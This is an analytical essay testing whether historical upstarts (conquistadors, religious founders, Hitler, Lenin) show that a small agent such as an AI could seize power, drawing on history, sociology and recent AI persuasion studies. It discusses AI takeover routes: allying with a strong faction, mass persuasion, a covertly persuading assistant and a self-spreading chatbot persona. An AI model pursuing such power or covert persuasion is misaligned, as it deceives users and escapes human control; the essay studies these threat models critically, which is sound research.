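Pizarro had 168 men when he met the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532. Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in a civil war and had a large army nearby. Pizarro invited him to a meeting, ambushed his attendants and took him hostage. He executed him the next year and took the capital, Cusco, with help from local factions that had opposed Atahualpa. The Spaniards then ruled through puppet emperors, one of whom rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake Cusco. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves, and didn't complete the conquest until 1572.

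Kokotajlo reports in *predictions questions about conquistadors* that Pizarro interviewed Cortés and learned from him before his own expedition, while the Incas had heard nothing of what had happened in Mexico.

Afonso usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and he aimed to control trade by holding strategic ports rather than rule whole empires. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, sometimes against enemies with more cannons. His superior ships let a small force choose where to fight and leave when it was losing. His attack on Aden failed in 1513 and he secured Hormuz only in 1515, so Kokotajlo's date of 1513 for the plan's completion is too early. Afonso was the Portuguese king's governor and had royal fleets behind him, so he is the least like an upstart of the three.

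### Whose war it was

Historians of Mexico now object to the idea that a small force conquered the Aztecs. Matthew Restall, in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021), points out that Spaniards made up less than 1 percent of the attackers during the siege. Most of the others were Nahuas, speakers of the region's main language, and many were subjects of the empire. Kokotajlo's own figures are similar. He counts about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allies, which makes the Spaniards 0.5 to 1.2 percent of the force.

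*Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight books on the conquests and calls it "misleading" to ask how a few Spaniards defeated massive empires. These books describe alliances that each party joined for its own reasons. Restall now regrets even the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often formed the alliances themselves.

Tlaxcala's leaders saw Cortés as useful against an old enemy. They also had reason to expect a good outcome because, as Carballo explains, empires in the region usually demanded tribute but left local politics and religion alone. Carballo adds that Spain wanted direct control. Even so, Tlaxcala kept some autonomy for the rest of the century.

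The Spaniards' share of the army is a poor measure of their contribution, because the coalition probably needed both them and Tlaxcala. Tlaxcala had fought the Mexica for decades without overthrowing them, and the Spaniards would have died without Tlaxcala's help.

### What the Spaniards brought

Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, agrees that the Spaniards could not have won alone, but argues that their technology kept their allies with them. Steel armour, horses and crossbows made the Spaniards very hard to beat on open ground. After his retreat from Tenochtitlan, Cortés campaigned for several weeks before losing a man. He could also ride into a hostile town and burn it, and had burned more than ten villages in Tlaxcala before its leaders made peace.

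Kokotajlo agrees that technology was important but thinks the Spaniards' lead was moderate. Many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and the Mexica came close to wiping them out several times. He also imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them and leaving. Kokotajlo doubts that these warriors would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew it better than Cortés did. He infers that the Spaniards had some other advantage, such as cunning.

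The other advantage may have been ships. Seven arrived with men and supplies in mid-1520, and three more in early 1521. Cortés also sent treasure abroad to buy horses and weapons. The 500 local warriors would have had no overseas source of men and supplies, so their failure wouldn't show that they lacked cunning.

Kokotajlo describes the conquests as "non-state entities conquering states", because Spain as a whole wasn't fighting. Restall likewise sees the conquistadors as free agents rather than royal soldiers. But they had a base in Spain's Caribbean colonies, which provided recruits, horses, gunpowder and a generation's experience of conquest. After a successful raid, the crown could grant legal title to the territory and send officials and settlers to hold it. Kokotajlo accepts that claiming to represent a powerful king may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro an audience.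 Cortés even gained reinforcements from Spanish infighting, when the men sent to arrest him ended up in his army.

The allies stayed only while the Spaniards looked likely to win. In late June 1521, the Mexica captured and executed 68 Spaniards, and tens of thousands of allied warriors went home. They returned in July. The usual explanation is that Mexica priests had promised victory within eight days and it hadn't come. Townsend suggests the allies returned because another ship had brought powder and crossbows. Her evidence is that Cortés mentions the ship just before the allies' return, which is suggestive but thin.

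Townsend also thinks that if Cortés had failed, another European expedition would soon have defeated the Aztecs. If she is right, the Europeans' technological lead was large and Cortés was replaceable. The conquest would then be a good precedent for an AI with far better technology than its opponents, but it wouldn't show that a slight advantage is enough to win.

### Disease and the withdrawn caveat

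Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, objected that Kokotajlo had badly underrated disease. He cited estimates that Old World diseases killed 90 to 95 percent of the Americas' native population, and noted that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa, where people had more immunity, until the late nineteenth century.

Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. He also argued that even a 90 percent loss would leave his conclusion largely intact. If a small force can conquer a region 10,000 times its size, dividing the region's strength by ten still leaves it 1,000 times as large. Barnett answered that strength doesn't shrink in proportion to population. A society that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command, and may be unable to organize any defence.

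Kokotajlo then added a caveat to his conclusion: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." Barnett thought this made the conclusion much less interesting, because an AI might not appear in such a time and because whatever caused the chaos would deserve more attention than the conqueror. Kokotajlo thought civil wars and unrest were common enough that the caveat mattered little. After reading three long histories, he withdrew the caveat and said his original claims were correct.

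The evidence from Mexico supports Barnett's mechanism better than his numbers. The 90 percent figure covers several epidemics over many decades. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) estimates that smallpox killed 5 to 8 million people in 1519 and 1520, and that epidemics beginning in 1545 and 1576 killed another 7 to 17 million. McCaa thinks fewer than half of the population died in 1520, with estimates ranging from a fifth to a third. One historian he criticizes thought the outbreak was mild.

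But smallpox killed rulers at a critical time. A new Mexica emperor normally raided subject towns to make them obey. When Cuitlahuac died, the young Cuauhtémoc took the throne but had no time for such raids, and Cortés won over the towns one by one. Cortés also lost allies to smallpox, including Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan lord who had done most to keep his people loyal to the Spanish.

Kokotajlo wrote down predictions before he started reading, which makes his change of mind easier to check. He was 80 percent confident that after reading he would give Cortés more than a 10 percent chance of winning without disease. His estimate did end up above 10 percent, and he thought it might even exceed 50 percent. An important reason was that Cortés "actually ruled all Mexico for several months before the disease arrived". Kokotajlo was reading a book by William Prescott, a nineteenth-century historian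 whose approach much recent scholarship rejects.

Townsend gives good reasons to doubt those months of rule. Cortés told nobody outside Mexico of this triumph at the time, although he had men who could build ships. Some accounts describe Moctezuma as a prisoner at one moment and in control at the next. Cortés also had a legal motive to claim an early surrender, since his king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or were won in a just war. Townsend thinks Cortés had been a guest and probably arrested Moctezuma only around April 1520, when Narváez arrived. Cortés's only battle for the capital before smallpox reached it ended in a disastrous retreat.

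In Peru the role of disease is less certain, though the civil war that Pizarro exploited is not in doubt. PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* describes smallpox sweeping through the camp of the emperor Huayna Capac in 1528. His death and that of his heir led to the war. Researchers have since found smallpox DNA in two people buried at an Inca-period site in Chile, but CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA* calls the evidence about what killed the emperor inconclusive.

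A better caveat than "chaos" may be that a small force needs an opponent with strong enemies. The Aztec empire was working normally when Cortés arrived, and no epidemic or civil war helped Afonso. But Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso all found local people who wanted help against a rival.

### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that his argument depends on selecting only successful cases, saying that the conquistadors did not have "many failed attempts and a few successes". Asked about failures after his talk, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He added that there were no other empires like those of the Aztecs and Incas to attack.

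Several of the failed expeditions were as large as the successful ones:

| Expedition | Approximate size | What it found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | 500 at landing | An empire with powerful enemies | Overthrew the empire |
| Ayllón, Atlantic coast of North America, 1526 | 600 colonists | Small communities and little food | About 150 returned |
| Narváez, Florida, 1528 | 300 on the march inland | Scattered towns and little food | Four survived |
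| Pizarro, Peru, 1532 | 168 | An empire divided by civil war | Overthrew the empire |
| Alvarado, northern Inca empire, 1534–35 | 500 Spaniards and many indigenous people | Snowbound mountains and Spanish rivals | Gave up |
| De Soto, southeastern North America, 1539–43 | 600 | Many separate chiefdoms | About half died; no conquest |

Hernando de Soto is the most informative case. He had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, and he brought more men and horses to Florida than Pizarro had at Atahualpa's capture. He also used Pizarro's methods, seizing chiefs to get food and porters and, in 1541, joining one chief in attacking another. Townsend counts de Soto's fighting in Alabama among the European victories against large odds. De Soto won his largest battle there, at Mabila in 1540, but lost much of his baggage and gained no lasting control. He died beside the Mississippi in 1542, and the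 survivors escaped to Mexico.

De Soto had much the same skill, experience and weapons in Florida as in Peru. The main difference was that North America was divided into many small chiefdoms, which were in some ways harder to conquer than an empire. There was no single ruler whose capture could bring a whole country under control, no empire-wide tribute system to take over, and no large bloc of subjects ready to revolt.

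Kokotajlo is right that few expeditions failed against great empires, but there were only two such empires to attack, and their size and organization helped the invaders succeed. If we don't know in advance whether an upstart will find a similar opportunity, the reference class should also include the expeditions that starved or froze.

Experienced Europeans could also fail. The New York Review of Books describes Paquiquineo, a Native American convert who had spent four years in Cuba and returned to Virginia in 1570 as translator for a Jesuit mission. Once the ships had left, he led a revolt that killed all but one of the Europeans, and Philip II of Spain cancelled further exploration of that coast. Although this was a mission rather than an invading army, the revolt shows how vulnerable a small party was to someone who understood it well.

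### A small part of a large coalition

In his talk, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror can start small, because each victory brings allies for the next battle.

Let *E* be the strength of an empire, *R* that of its local rivals and *n* that of the newcomers. If the rivals join the newcomers, the coalition needs *n* + *R* > *E* to win. On the view Kokotajlo opposes, the newcomers would need *n* > *E* + *R*. With *E* = 100, *R* = 95 and *n* = 6, the newcomers have about 3 percent of the total strength, but they decide the war by joining the rivals.

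This explains how the empire falls, but not why the newcomers end up ruling. After the victory, they have 6 units of strength and their former allies have 95. The Spaniards in Mexico were in roughly this position in August 1521. Restall writes that Tlaxcala and another city-state, Tetzcoco, were then poised to dominate the region, and that about a thousand Spaniards were far from controlling it. Fighting continued for another 26 years. More Spaniards kept arriving by ship, epidemics kept killing the people who outnumbered them, and their former allies never united against them.

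Cortés is therefore good evidence that a conqueror needn't be stronger than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo compares his conquest to a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the advised side wins and the advisers gradually become the real rulers. An AI could gain power this way with far fewer resources than a great power has, as long as a strong faction wanted its help.

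But Cortés already had advantages when he set out. He had been a magistrate in Cuba with an estate of his own, and he landed with 500 armed men, warhorses and cannons, within reach of a Spanish colony. An AI with equivalent advantages would already have computers, money and people working for it. A program that had just escaped from a laboratory would first have to get all of these, and we can learn little from Cortés's campaign about how it could.

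Cortés also needed his potential opponents to stay divided. After driving the Spaniards out in 1520, the Mexica tried to rally the other native kingdoms against them. The defeated army was sheltering in Tlaxcala, where Maxixcatzin, one of the rulers, had to persuade his people not to abandon it.

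## How founders of movements win followers

Cortés's allies stayed with him while they expected him to win. The founder of a new religion or political movement usually starts with no victories and little money, yet some have won followers who gave up their homes, savings or lives. In his version of the argument from upstarts, Scott Alexander attributes this to persuasive skill, which he says a superhuman AI would have more of.

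### Charisma depends on the followers

The German sociologist Max Weber distinguished three grounds on which people accept someone's authority in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920. They may obey an official because the law gives the office its powers, a king because their ancestors obeyed kings, or a person because they believe he has exceptional, perhaps superhuman, powers. Weber called the third kind charismatic authority. An upstart can have it without holding an office or inheriting a throne.

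For Weber, charisma depends on how followers regard the leader, whether or not the leader deserves it. He used Joseph Smith, the founder of the Latter-day Saints, as an example, though he remarked that Smith may have been a sophisticated swindler. Charismatic authority lasts only while followers recognize it, and Weber expected it to disappear if the leader kept failing or brought them no benefit. A commanding manner may help a leader win recognition, but people in one town can dismiss as a crank someone who was accepted as a prophet in another. Charisma therefore depends on the leader's circumstances as well as skill.

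If we infer a leader's charisma from the size of the following, we can't then use that charisma to explain why the following is so large. We learn more by looking at who joined first, and why, before the following was large enough to impress people.

### Joseph Smith

In 1827 Joseph Smith, a 21-year-old farmhand in western New York, told his family that an angel had let him take a set of golden plates from a hill. His parents and siblings believed him. Oliver Cowdery, a schoolteacher who lodged with Smith's parents, heard about the plates and became his scribe. The family of Cowdery's friend David Whitmer gave the two men a place to finish the manuscript. Martin Harris, a prosperous neighbour, mortgaged his farm to pay for printing 5,000 copies of the Book of Mormon. Eleven men signed statements that they had seen the plates, and all but Harris and Cowdery were Smiths or Whitmers by birth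 or marriage.

The biggest early gain also came through an acquaintance. In the autumn of 1830 four missionaries stopped near Kirtland, Ohio, where one of them, Parley Pratt, knew a preacher named Sidney Rigdon. Rigdon was already telling his congregation that someone needed to restore the original Christian church. Rigdon joined, and within weeks so did more than a hundred people in the area, while Smith was still in New York.

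Smith offered a new scripture, a steady flow of revelations and a church in which ordinary men could be priests. His family were the first believers, Harris provided money, and Rigdon brought a congregation that already accepted much of his message. Years of competing revivals had also left many people in the region, including Smith's relatives, unsure which church to join.

### Hong Xiuquan

Hong Xiuquan, a village schoolteacher in southern China, failed the civil service examination four times. After the third failure, in 1837, he fell ill and had visions of an old man in heaven who gave him a sword to fight demons. In 1843, after failing again, he read some Christian tracts and concluded that the old man was God and that he himself was the younger brother of Jesus. His first converts were relatives and neighbours, including a fellow teacher called Feng Yunshan.

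In 1844 Hong and Feng went to preach in the neighbouring province of Guangxi, where Hong had relatives. Hong went home within the year, but Feng stayed and organized a society of God Worshippers in the hills around Thistle Mountain. When Hong returned in 1847, he found about 2,000 followers, most of whom had never met him. Many were Hakka like Hong, members of a minority whose ancestors had come from the north and who were fighting longer-settled neighbours over land. The society offered them both salvation and protection from rival villages and bandits.

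While Hong was away again in 1848, a charcoal burner named Yang Xiuqing began to fall into trances and speak as God the Father. Hong accepted the voice as genuine. Yang became the chief commander of the Taiping rebellion, which broke out in 1851 and took the great city of Nanjing two years later. Speaking as God, Yang once sentenced Hong to a beating. In 1856 Hong had Yang and thousands of his followers killed.

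Hong supplied the visions and the doctrine, Feng built the congregation, and Yang provided much of the discipline and generalship. Yang's trances illustrate Weber's point. Hong's authority depended on other people believing that heaven spoke through him, so when Yang convinced them that it spoke through him too, he gained authority even over Hong.

### Shoko Asahara

Shoko Asahara was a partially blind acupuncturist whom a Japanese court had fined for selling fake medicines. In 1984 he opened a yoga class in Tokyo with about fifteen students. He and some of his early followers had belonged to Agonshu, an established new religion. Unlike Smith and Hong, he soon reached many strangers through the media. In 1985 occult magazines printed a photograph that seemed to show him levitating, and he later published a series of books.

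Curious readers could visit a yoga centre, where they met members and did breathing exercises that produced strong physical sensations, which many attributed to Asahara's powers. He renamed his group Aum Shinrikyo in 1987. Its most committed followers gave it their property, broke with their families and lived in its communes. Some were science graduates who found ordinary careers empty. Hideo Murai, who had studied astrophysics, ran the group's scientific work, and the chemist Masami Tsuchiya made the nerve gas sarin. In March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people.

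A person can be very bad at persuading the public and still have followers who will kill when asked. When Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament in 1990, they all lost, and he received only 1,783 votes. Yet by 1995 he had about 10,000 followers in Japan, more than a thousand of whom lived as renunciants. He supplied the teaching and the claim to supernatural power, but he couldn't have made sarin himself.

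### Conversion through personal ties

Failed prophets presumably also start with their families and friends, so we need to compare joiners with non-joiners to learn what makes people join.

*Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) proposed a model of conversion based on the first American mission of the Unification Church, the Korean movement whose members outsiders called Moonies. A convert has felt strong tension for a long time, tends to see problems in religious terms and is already looking for a new faith. The convert then meets the group at a turning point in life, forms an emotional bond with a member, has few competing ties outside and spends a lot of time with the group. Stark later recalled that the first converts were a housewife the missionary lodged with and two of her neighbours. Some of their husbands joined next, followed by the husbands' friends from work. Lectures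 and publicity aimed at strangers had brought in almost nobody.

Much of the model failed when tested. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, found little support for it as a whole among American converts to a Japanese Buddhist movement. According to an encyclopedia entry by Breschel, Lofland later maintained that he had never meant it for wider use. But Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, compared ten case studies of different groups and found that two conditions, emotional bonds with members and intensive contact with them, held up much better than the rest.

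Stark and William Bainbridge's 1980 article *Networks of Faith* reported that when Mormon missionaries in Washington State knocked on strangers' doors, about one attempt in a thousand led to a conversion. When they met someone in the home of a Mormon friend or relative, about half of attempts did. Friendship can't account for the whole 500-fold difference, because people who agree to meet a missionary at a friend's house are usually interested already, and the friend has often spent months preparing them.

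Even intensive contact with a movement usually fails to win followers. For *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the British sociologist Eileen Barker followed about a thousand people who had attended residential Unification Church workshops in and around London in 1979. Critics accused the church of brainwashing people at such events. About 90 percent had nothing more to do with the church. Only 8 percent joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4 percent were still members two years later.

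If members do most of the recruiting, the founder's own persuasiveness has less effect on the final size of the movement. Suppose that the founder personally wins *k* followers a year, and that the existing members increase their number by a fraction *g* each year through friends and relatives, after subtracting those who leave. After *n* years the movement has

*k* × ((1 + *g*)ⁿ − 1) / *g*

members. With *k* = 20 and *g* = 0.2, that is about 23,600 after thirty years, compared with 600 if only the founder recruited. A founder who was twice as persuasive in person would have about 47,300. But if the original founder had members who recruited slightly better, with *g* = 0.25, the movement would have about 64,500. Founders can affect *g* too, by giving members a story worth repeating or a reason to stay, which are different skills from winning over a stranger.

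### Did oratory make Hitler?

Hitler is the usual example of a man who won power through his speeches. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tested this with data on his 455 public appearances between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his speaking, and the election of March 1933. Total attendance was at least 4.5 million, counting people once for every speech they heard. The Nazi share of the vote rose from less than 3 percent in 1928 to more than 37 percent in July 1932.

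Hitler tended to speak in large, easily reached places, where the vote might have changed differently even without his speeches. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated how likely he was to visit each of about 1,000 counties, using features such as its population, its earlier Nazi vote and its distance from an airfield. They matched counties near a speech with similar ones farther away and compared how their votes changed.

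Most of the estimated effects were within one percentage point of zero, and few were statistically significant. The only clearly positive one was in the presidential runoff of April 1932. President Hindenburg had limited the campaign to six days and did not campaign himself, while Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances. Hitler still lost, and the effect was far too small to change the result. Selb and Munzert also found no sign that larger audiences or repeated visits made a difference.

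These results make it hard to believe that Hitler's speeches hypnotized the voters who heard them. His reputation as a speaker could still have raised the Nazi vote equally everywhere, which a comparison between counties would miss. Selb and Munzert think this effect was small, because most newspapers and radio stations were hostile to him. His speeches may also have mattered more inside the party than among voters. When he joined in 1919, the party had a few dozen members, and within months he was filling Munich beer halls and bringing in much of its income. The study begins in 1927 and doesn't measure fund-raising or the devotion of existing members.

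In *Bowling for Fascism*, Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017) studied who joined the Nazi Party rather than who voted for it. They used old city directories to count 22,127 clubs and associations in 229 German towns, including choirs, gymnastics clubs and rabbit breeders' societies, and used a sample of party membership cards to compare how many people joined in each town. In towns with more clubs per head than the median, about 35 of every 1,000 inhabitants joined between 1925 and January 1933, compared with 28 in the other towns. After adjusting for population, religion and the share of manual workers, towns with one standard deviation more clubs per head had rates of joining at least 15 percent higher.

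The link also held for chess, hiking and music clubs, so military clubs weren't the whole explanation. Nazi sympathies probably hadn't created the clubs, because Satyanath and colleagues found a similar link when they used the density of clubs in the 1860s, long before there were any Nazis. Within individual German states the link was only about half as strong, so regional differences may account for part of it.

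People often joined the Nazi party as people convert to a new religion, through someone they knew. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, belonged to two gymnastics clubs and recruited many of their members after he joined the Nazis in 1929. Another man had considered the party a group of criminals until he discovered that a quiet colleague he admired was one of its local leaders. Satyanath and colleagues also cite a study of party members in towns without a branch, which found that those with four or more club memberships or similar ties were 18 times more likely to found one than those with none.

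Clubs mattered most to Nazi recruitment between 1925 and 1928, when few people knew a Nazi personally. They made little difference in states with stable governments. The number of speeches Hitler gave in a town in the early 1930s had no significant relationship with how many people joined the party there. Selb and Munzert put more weight on conditions such as mass unemployment than on oratory. If persuasion as skilled as Hitler's moved so few votes, his career is a poor guide to the minimum a better persuader could achieve by talking to voters.

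### AI systems as persuaders

There is now experimental evidence that a machine can be more persuasive than people, at least in a short written conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people chat with either an AI or a human trying to persuade them. The humans included professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to 1,000 pounds.

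Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems moved people's opinions on British policy questions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 6.9 for the canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary people. Debaters who then practised against the AI were still about four points behind it. Their disadvantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person. Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from fitting more factual claims into a conversation, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

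The AI also did better at getting people to act. In another experiment, people could give some of a one-pound bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The donors also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, so its strengths aren't limited to listing facts.

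The effects faded within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

A chatbot that people use every day could try to persuade them many times. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether many small attempts add up. They built an assistant and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks, the assistant began to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034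 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

The covert arguments were rare and brief. Universal basic income came up in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered it. But low exposure can't be the whole explanation, because users whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard the arguments more often and were no more persuaded. Users also rated the covert assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues had told the assistant to be subtle. A company willing to argue more openly might persuade more people, but it would also be easier to catch.

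In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's success at persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world. Campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to these systems, but he sees no evidence that the systems are working for them. The experiments suggest that this is partly because people seldom sit through a long political argument with a machine outside a paid study.

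### From an opinion to a commitment

None of these experiments tested whether people would take risks for years, which is what an upstart most needs from followers. Giving away part of a one-pound bonus is a much smaller commitment than mortgaging a farm, as Martin Harris did. The AI's advantage in changing opinions also may not carry over to winning commitment. Most of that advantage came from the number of claims it made, whereas research on conversion suggests that friendship and time spent together are what win people over.

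But an AI could supply some of both. It can talk to millions of people at once, each for hours every day, remembering what they said and never losing patience. At the Mormon missionaries' rate of one conversion per thousand strangers, a million first conversations would produce a thousand converts, more than three times the membership of Smith's church at the end of its first year.

Some people have already become strongly attached to chatbots. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Some of the protesters described GPT-4o as a friend or partner. That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

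Some users have gone further and recruited for a chatbot. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes people who believed they had awakened a conscious persona in their chatbot. They posted manifestos and prompts it had written, so that others could summon the same persona. This is the closest thing so far to a movement with a machine as its prophet. But Lopez collected the cases from online posts, so we don't know how common they are, and posting prompts requires far less sacrifice than joining Aum did.

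Asahara's renunciants lived together, pooled their money and took orders from him. People attached to a chatbot are mostly strangers to one another, and each talks to a separate copy that shares no plan with the others. They also depend on the company that runs the chatbot. OpenAI, for example, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests from its admirers.

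## Crises that open the way to power

A founder with devoted followers can stay powerless for years. Lenin had led the Bolsheviks since 1903, but at the start of 1917 they were a small illegal party and he was living in Zurich. Hitler had led the Nazi Party since 1921, and in 1928 it won 2.6 percent of the vote. Both men came to power after disasters they hadn't caused, a world war in Lenin's case and an economic depression in Hitler's.

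The sociologist Theda Skocpol put the case for the role of circumstances most strongly in *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), a comparison of the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. The book's best-known line, quoted in Lawson's *Happy Anniversary?* (2019), is "revolutions are not made, they come". In her view, revolutionaries take over a state that has already broken down rather than bringing down a working one.

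In *France, Russia, China*, an article that preceded the book, Skocpol explained that three things came together in each case. The central administration and army stopped working, peasants rebelled across the country, and a political movement from the margins of the elite was ready to take over. The breakdown came from foreign pressure, usually war, and not from the revolutionaries. In France, the American War of Independence exhausted the king's credit, and courts full of landowners blocked new taxes. Army officers, mostly privileged themselves, were then unwilling to suppress the resistance. Skocpol argues that organized revolutionary leaders could greatly affect their societies only after such a breakdown.

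### Russia in 1905 and 1917

Skocpol's best evidence is a comparison of Russia's revolutions in 1905 and 1917. Many of the same groups took part in both, with the same grievances. The 1905 revolution came during a losing war with Japan, but that war was short and far away. The government made peace, promised reforms to gain time, and brought troops back from the Far East. The army obeyed orders and crushed the revolution. In 1917 Russia couldn't easily leave the First World War, and the soldiers stationed in its cities were mostly new recruits who were tired of the fighting.

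Read (2014), in *Revolutions (Russian Empire)*, describes how quickly the old order collapsed. On 26 February, by the Russian calendar of the time, soldiers in the capital, Petrograd, joined the demonstrators and fired on the police. Six of the seven front commanders then urged Tsar Nicholas II to abdicate, hoping a new government would fight the war better, and he abdicated on 2 March. Historians disagree about whether the crowds or the generals mattered more, but Lenin has little part in either account.

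Liberal and conservative politicians formed a Provisional Government, while workers and soldiers sent deputies to a council called the Petrograd Soviet. Both bodies had a claim to authority, an arrangement known as dual power. Read objects to the term because the Soviet at first recognized the government and acted as a pressure group.

The government was weak mainly because it couldn't rely on the army. Soldiers had elected committees that were willing to defend Russia but not to attack. In June the government launched an offensive anyway, and it was a disaster. In early July, armed sailors, soldiers and workers could have overthrown the government, which survived only because all the left-wing parties, including the Bolsheviks, refused to lead them. The government then closed the Bolshevik newspapers, and Lenin fled to Finland.

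In late August General Kornilov, the commander-in-chief, moved troops towards Petrograd. The prime minister, Alexander Kerensky, stopped him by arming the Soviet and releasing political prisoners. Many officers now hated Kerensky for betraying Kornilov, and the left distrusted him for having worked with Kornilov, so almost nobody was willing to defend the government.

The Bolshevik party grew after the state had broken down. RemNote's *Russian Revolution*, a set of study notes, puts its membership at roughly 24,000 in February and 200,000 in September. History Hit's *How Did the Bolsheviks Come to Power?* gives 240,000 for the summer, compared with a million for the rival Socialist Revolutionaries. All these numbers are rough, but by either count most Bolsheviks had joined in the previous few months.

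Lenin's own contribution was mainly two decisions. When he returned in April, he told his party to give the Provisional Government no support. Other socialist parties joined the government and shared the blame for its failures, but the Bolsheviks didn't. In September, while hiding in Helsinki, he urged the party to seize power. According to Read, Lenin understood the opportunity before anyone else, and his demand "mystified and alarmed" the party's Central Committee. On 10 October the committee voted ten to two for an uprising, and the Bolsheviks took the capital about two weeks later. Leon Trotsky, who organized the operation, later doubted that he could have overcome the other leaders' resistance without Lenin.

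So Lenin may well have been indispensable in October, but only because of a collapse that he had done little to bring about.

### The Nazi vote and the slump

Skocpol's theory was about agrarian monarchies, and Germany in 1932 was an industrial republic whose army and civil service still worked. But the Nazi vote also depended heavily on a crisis.

| Election | Nazi share of the vote | Nazi seats |
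|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% | 12 |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | 107 |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | 230 |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | 196 |

The seat numbers come from the Bundestag's *Mandate im Reichstag 1919*. The Nazi Party had done even worse in the prosperous years before 1928. It won between 1.6 and 2.5 percent of the vote in the state elections of 1926 and 1927, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Adolf Hitler and the Nazi Rise to Power, 1918–1933*. Unemployment rose from 1.4 million to 5.6 million between 1928 and 1932.

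Much else changed in those years, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the slump caused the Nazi gains. Doerr, Gissler and colleagues therefore compared 209 cities that a single bank failure had affected differently (*Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, 2022). Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, collapsed in July 1931 and set off a general banking crisis. The researchers counted a city as exposed if Danatbank had a branch there or if the bank's clients owned an above-average share of local company assets.

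The Nazi share of the vote rose by an average of 17.2 percentage points between September 1930 and July 1932. Exposure to the failed Danatbank added 2.9 points, which is 17 percent of the average gain, or 0.43 standard deviations. In cities with a long history of antisemitism, the effect was about 6 points. The Nazi vote share had been no higher in exposed cities than in others at any election before the collapse, so the bank's failure probably caused the difference.

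About 46 percent of the cities were exposed to Danatbank, so this local effect accounts for only about 1.3 of the 17.2 points. The comparison can't measure how much the banking crisis helped the Nazis everywhere, including in cities where Danatbank did no business.

Dresdner Bank's failure in the same month did similar economic damage but didn't produce the same surge in Nazi votes, probably because Nazi newspapers had made Danatbank's Jewish manager, Jakob Goldschmidt, the scapegoat for the crisis and had largely ignored the managers of other banks. Hardship evidently helped the Nazis more when their propaganda gave people someone to blame, so the party's own efforts mattered too.

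Government policy made the slump worse. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, cut spending and raised taxes by emergency decree. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) studied these measures in about a hundred cities and a thousand districts over four elections. Where austerity was one standard deviation greater, the Nazi vote was a quarter to half a standard deviation higher. *Fiscal austerity and the rise of the Nazis* (2020), by the same researchers, put this difference at two to five percentage points. They found a similar link when they compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of a state border, which had similar economies but different budgets.

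The unemployed were more likely to turn to the Communists, while the Nazis seem to have gained more support from people who were slightly better off and still had something to lose from higher taxes and smaller benefits.

In the second half of 1932, a new chancellor began to relax austerity and the economy showed signs of recovery. According to History Today, the Nazis lost 2 million votes in the November election, little more than three months after their best result. Hitler is unlikely to have become a much worse politician in that time. He became chancellor the following January, while his party's support was falling.

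### The same person ten years earlier

If circumstances explain most of a rise, the same person with the same skill should have failed in other circumstances. We can test this with Lenin and Hitler, who were both already trying to gain power ten years before they succeeded. In the formula *f*(*s*, *c*), this test keeps *s* fixed and changes only *c*.

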